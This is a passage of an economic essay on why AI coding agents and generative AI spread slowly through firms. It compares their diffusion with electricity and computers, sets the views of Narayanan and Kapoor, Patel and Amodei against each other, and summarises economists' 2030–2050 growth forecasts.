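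| Claude Opus 4.5, late November 2025 | 6 months | 10 months | 8 months |

Copilot began as autocomplete, so counting from 2022 gives the lag for AI coding tools in general, not for agents. There is also a case for the latest starting date, since the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" (reproduced in Willison 2026). But Claude was already writing about half of Anthropic's merged code by October, so agents evidently worked for some people earlier. They may have become good enough for different kinds of code at different times.

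The lag is longer at later steps. In data to August 2026, 18 months after the preview, Chen and Stratton found the first sign that agents had raised the number of tasks completed at firms, though the result was of borderline significance. National productivity figures still show no clear effect. Generative AI reached 41% of US workers about three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and AI of any kind reached 25% of firms after four years, by the Census Bureau's count.

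### Electric motors and computers

Electricity is the standard example of slow diffusion. By 1900, about 16 years after a factory first used an electric motor, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, according to the economic historian Paul David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). Only 3% of homes had electric light. Devine (1983) reports that motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery by 1929.

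The gain in productivity also came late. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute) cites David's finding that electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in the productivity statistics. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to machines that had to stand near them. Owners who replaced only the engine gained little. The large savings came once each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory around the flow of work, with new training and management practices. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the resulting surge to the years after the First World War and finds that it saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

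The 45 years that motors took to reach 78% and the 15 months that Claude took to reach 80% at Anthropic are not a fair comparison. The first figure covers every factory in the country, most of which had already paid for working steam engines, while the second covers one company, which makes the tool. It is fairer to compare motors with AI across firms in general. Most firms that use AI told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that they had changed nothing in their business for it.

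Computers took less time than electricity to raise productivity, but still many years. IBM launched its first personal computer in 1981. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Peck 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*). The productivity boom that economists associate with computers began around 1996.

Technology adoption lags have been long but falling. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of that fall may come from the method, because a technology invented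 in 2005 has not existed long enough to show a 40-year lag.

These averages are a poor forecast for AI because they measure how late a technology arrives in a country, and a chatbot can arrive in most countries on the day of its release. Countries can still differ in how much people use it, and that difference can last. In developing countries, the intensity of use averages only 53% of the level in advanced economies. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies stop following the S-shaped curve once researchers count how intensively adopters use them. A forecaster who fits that curve to the number of AI users therefore cannot assume that hours of use or spending will follow it.

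### What AI speeds up and what it leaves alone

AI spreads through phones and computers that people already own, and the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. The internet reached homes more gradually. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recall how people waited for computers to become affordable, practised at work or at a friend's house, and then bought a slow connection to a web with few sites. AI users skip most of that wait, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because access was just one of many steps.

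The use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, supports this point. For almost a year after OpenAI added them, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then increased their use dramatically by selecting the model automatically.

Whether AI has spread faster than earlier technologies depends on whether one measures the number of users or how much they use it. About 40% of US adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But trying a chatbot is free, and buying a computer in the early 1980s was a large commitment. In August 2024 generative AI was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, so Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, think AI may have spread much more slowly than the computer when measured by intensity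 of use.

Cheap access to AI does not by itself change how a firm works. Peck describes a dinner of personnel executives at which one had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought, and others said that entire workflows might need a redesign. A consultant told her that at almost every company, individuals have reported gains that do not appear in the company's results. Anthropic's prospectus lists resistance to change within organisations as an obstacle to its growth.

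Fear of liability also stops projects that might otherwise work. Banks worry about hacking and about having to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want. Rob Hornby, who co-heads the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable further down the chain is stopping. Better models may make fewer of these purchases, but somebody still has to decide who pays for the rest.

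In medicine and criminal justice, caution has delayed adoption by decades. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple methods that are decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already recognised.

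### Three explanations for the lag

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Their forecast does not assume that AI will stop improving. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering a product that somebody answers for. AI has greatly sped up execution. They expect people to keep doing the other two, partly because a decision that every firm can hand to AI no longer gives any firm an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. Societies can also use the law to keep people accountable, even if there is no longer a technical reason to supervise AI.

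They conclude that making the middle part, coding, instant and perfect would now change little. Whether that is true depends on how much time coding still takes. They cite studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. By Amdahl's law, removing 9% of the work makes a developer 1.1 times as fast, while removing 61% makes them 2.6 times as fast.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the lag comes from the models' own shortcomings. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs require. He borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants join an unfamiliar economy quickly, so an AI with the same abilities could too. Patel thinks such an AI should be even easier to take on than a person, since it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could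 copy a version that had already proved itself instead of risking a bad hire.

Patel believes the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. A biologist told him that part of her work is deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and each job involves hundreds of these small judgements, which a human assistant can learn from a few corrections. He thinks building a training process for each would cost more than it saves.

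He uses revenue to test whether models can do what office workers do. If they could, he argues, firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for them. He puts wages worldwide at more than $50 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.14% of that. The gap is still very large, but it has narrowed quickly, since the company's revenue was running at only about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026.

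Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered this argument in February 2026 in an interview by Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He describes one fast exponential for capability and another, slightly later, for AI's spread through the economy. His main evidence is Claude Code, which startups adopt many months earlier than large companies, even though developers at both can set it up equally easily. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and leaders have to understand why they should spend $50 million on it before planning how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. He thinks AI will spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

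### How the three answer one another

Amodei's example is a good reply to Patel, because the startup and the large company use the same model for similar work. The immigrant comparison also leaves out the contracts, references and courts that can assign blame, which firms already have when they hire people. Few of these exist for AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that an agent cannot be accountable for its work in the way an engineer can, however well it learns.

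Patel could reply that many of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are abilities the models lack. Hospitals have good reason to be wary of Epic's sepsis tool, for example, because it missed most of the cases it was meant to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that AI products must learn each workplace separately because firms keep much of their knowledge in employees' heads. A model that learned on the job as people do would remove much of that obstacle. The disagreement is partly about words, since Patel counts the failure to acquire this unwritten knowledge as a limit of the model, while they count the knowledge itself as a feature of the organisation.

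Amodei conceded to Patel that models must become more reliable at operating a computer before they can take on jobs such as video editing, and he does not claim that current models match people at everything. But he doubts that learning on the job is essential, because a coding agent can read a whole codebase at once, which gives it much of what a new employee takes months to learn. Patel objects that few other jobs have so much of their knowledge stored in files.

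Critics can also use Amodei's own evidence against him. His company's product Claude Code is used for programming, where there are few legal barriers and work can be checked quickly, so it may be spreading about as fast as any AI product can. Yet in February he estimated that coding models were speeding up total progress by only 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, even though he said AI had already been writing 90% of the code at Anthropic for some time.

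### Testing the explanations

None of the three has set out a full list of predictions, but their arguments imply different answers to questions that data can address.

| | Narayanan and Kapoor | Patel | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after a much better model appears | Rises gradually | Rises quickly wherever the missing ability was the obstacle | Rises within months, first in startups |
| Firms that do similar work with the same model | Differ widely for years | Get similar results | Differ until the slower firms catch up |
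| New firms built around AI | Outgrow old firms where law and customers allow it | Gain little until models can learn on the job | Lead, but old firms follow fairly soon |

Existing users sharply increase their use of AI when models improve. Developers who had adopted Claude Code early made many more commits after Opus 4.5 was released in late November 2025. In early 2026, use also grew faster at organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise, regardless of when they had bought it. These results support Patel's view, as does the conclusion of Demirer and colleagues that better models mattered more than practice.

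First adoption by firms moved more slowly, and growth in the Census rate picked up only after April 2026. If better agents caused the faster growth, most of their effect took several months to appear. That fits Amodei's account well, although cheaper models and more publicity could have produced the same pattern.

The starting dates for coding agents give a rough way to divide the lag between its causes. Agents were starting more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests 19 months after the Claude Code preview. If they only became good enough for most developers with Opus 4.5, nine of those months were a wait for better models and the other ten were diffusion. Patel's explanation would then account for nearly half of the delay. The true split is uncertain because the models kept improving during the last ten months too.

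Although US businesses have access to the same models, the top 1% spend more than 600 times as much on AI per employee as the typical one. Patel could still be right, because a software company and a chain of dental clinics need different things from a model, and it may be good enough for only one of them. Schubert's study of remote work gives better evidence for an organisational cause. Firms pushed into remote work by outside pressure later sought more staff with generative AI skills, which the models' abilities can't explain. However, the effect was modest and limited to job advertisements.

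Peck quotes Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, who concludes from flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins outside the technology sector that AI has brought no financial payoff there. Flat averages can't establish that, because only 5.7% of large non-technology companies had built AI deeply into their business in 2025, and even big gains at those companies would hardly move the average. A flat average is compatible with all three explanations.

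Evidence on new firms is the thinnest. If old habits are the main obstacle, a new company that uses AI from the start should outperform older rivals. The history of electricity gives some reason to expect this, since a new factory could choose its layout freely. McElheran and colleagues also found that older manufacturers lost the most productivity after adopting AI. Anthropic has grown faster than almost any earlier company, but it sells AI, so its growth does not show that using AI gives a firm an advantage. Some investors are buying ordinary businesses, such as dental and accounting practices, to rebuild them around AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early to judge the results.

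App stores offer a partial test of whether obstacles inside large organisations cause the lag. A lone developer with a coding agent has no committees, old software or legal department, yet the surge in new apps has not increased the total use of new apps. Avoiding those obstacles was evidently not enough, because these developers still had to find something people wanted and get people to notice it. Neither slow-moving institutions nor the abilities Patel says AI lacks fully describe that problem.

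### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Forecasters can separate the two main causes of the lag by assuming that the capabilities arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises a survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms everyone at many tasks, runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI can complete five-day coding tasks and run laboratories with some supervision.

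Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year. The full working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports the same median for every group, including employees of AI companies. Official and private forecasts are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 3.5% growth in 2050. The last ten-year period of faster US growth was 1992 to 2001.

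One additional percentage point seems little for machines that can do nearly everything. Patel's explanation cannot account for this, because the scenario assumes that AI has the abilities he says it lacks. The economists gave written reasons closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's, citing the decades that earlier technologies took, work that still depends on people, and the years needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some also cited ageing populations, trade wars and falling immigration.

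In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and they attributed roughly half of the fall to AI. This decline would by itself reduce growth by about half a percentage point a year, so output per worker would rise faster than one would infer from the 3.5% figure.

An extra percentage point of growth also compounds. If US output grew by 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% from its current level of about $34 trillion, it would be about $1.9 trillion a year higher after five years and 25% higher by 2050. So the economists disagree less than it seems with people who expect AI to earn trillions of dollars, and mainly expect it to take longer.

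They were also very unsure. Their 80% interval for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario runs from 1% to 7% a year. At 1% the economy would take about 70 years to double, and at 7% about 10.
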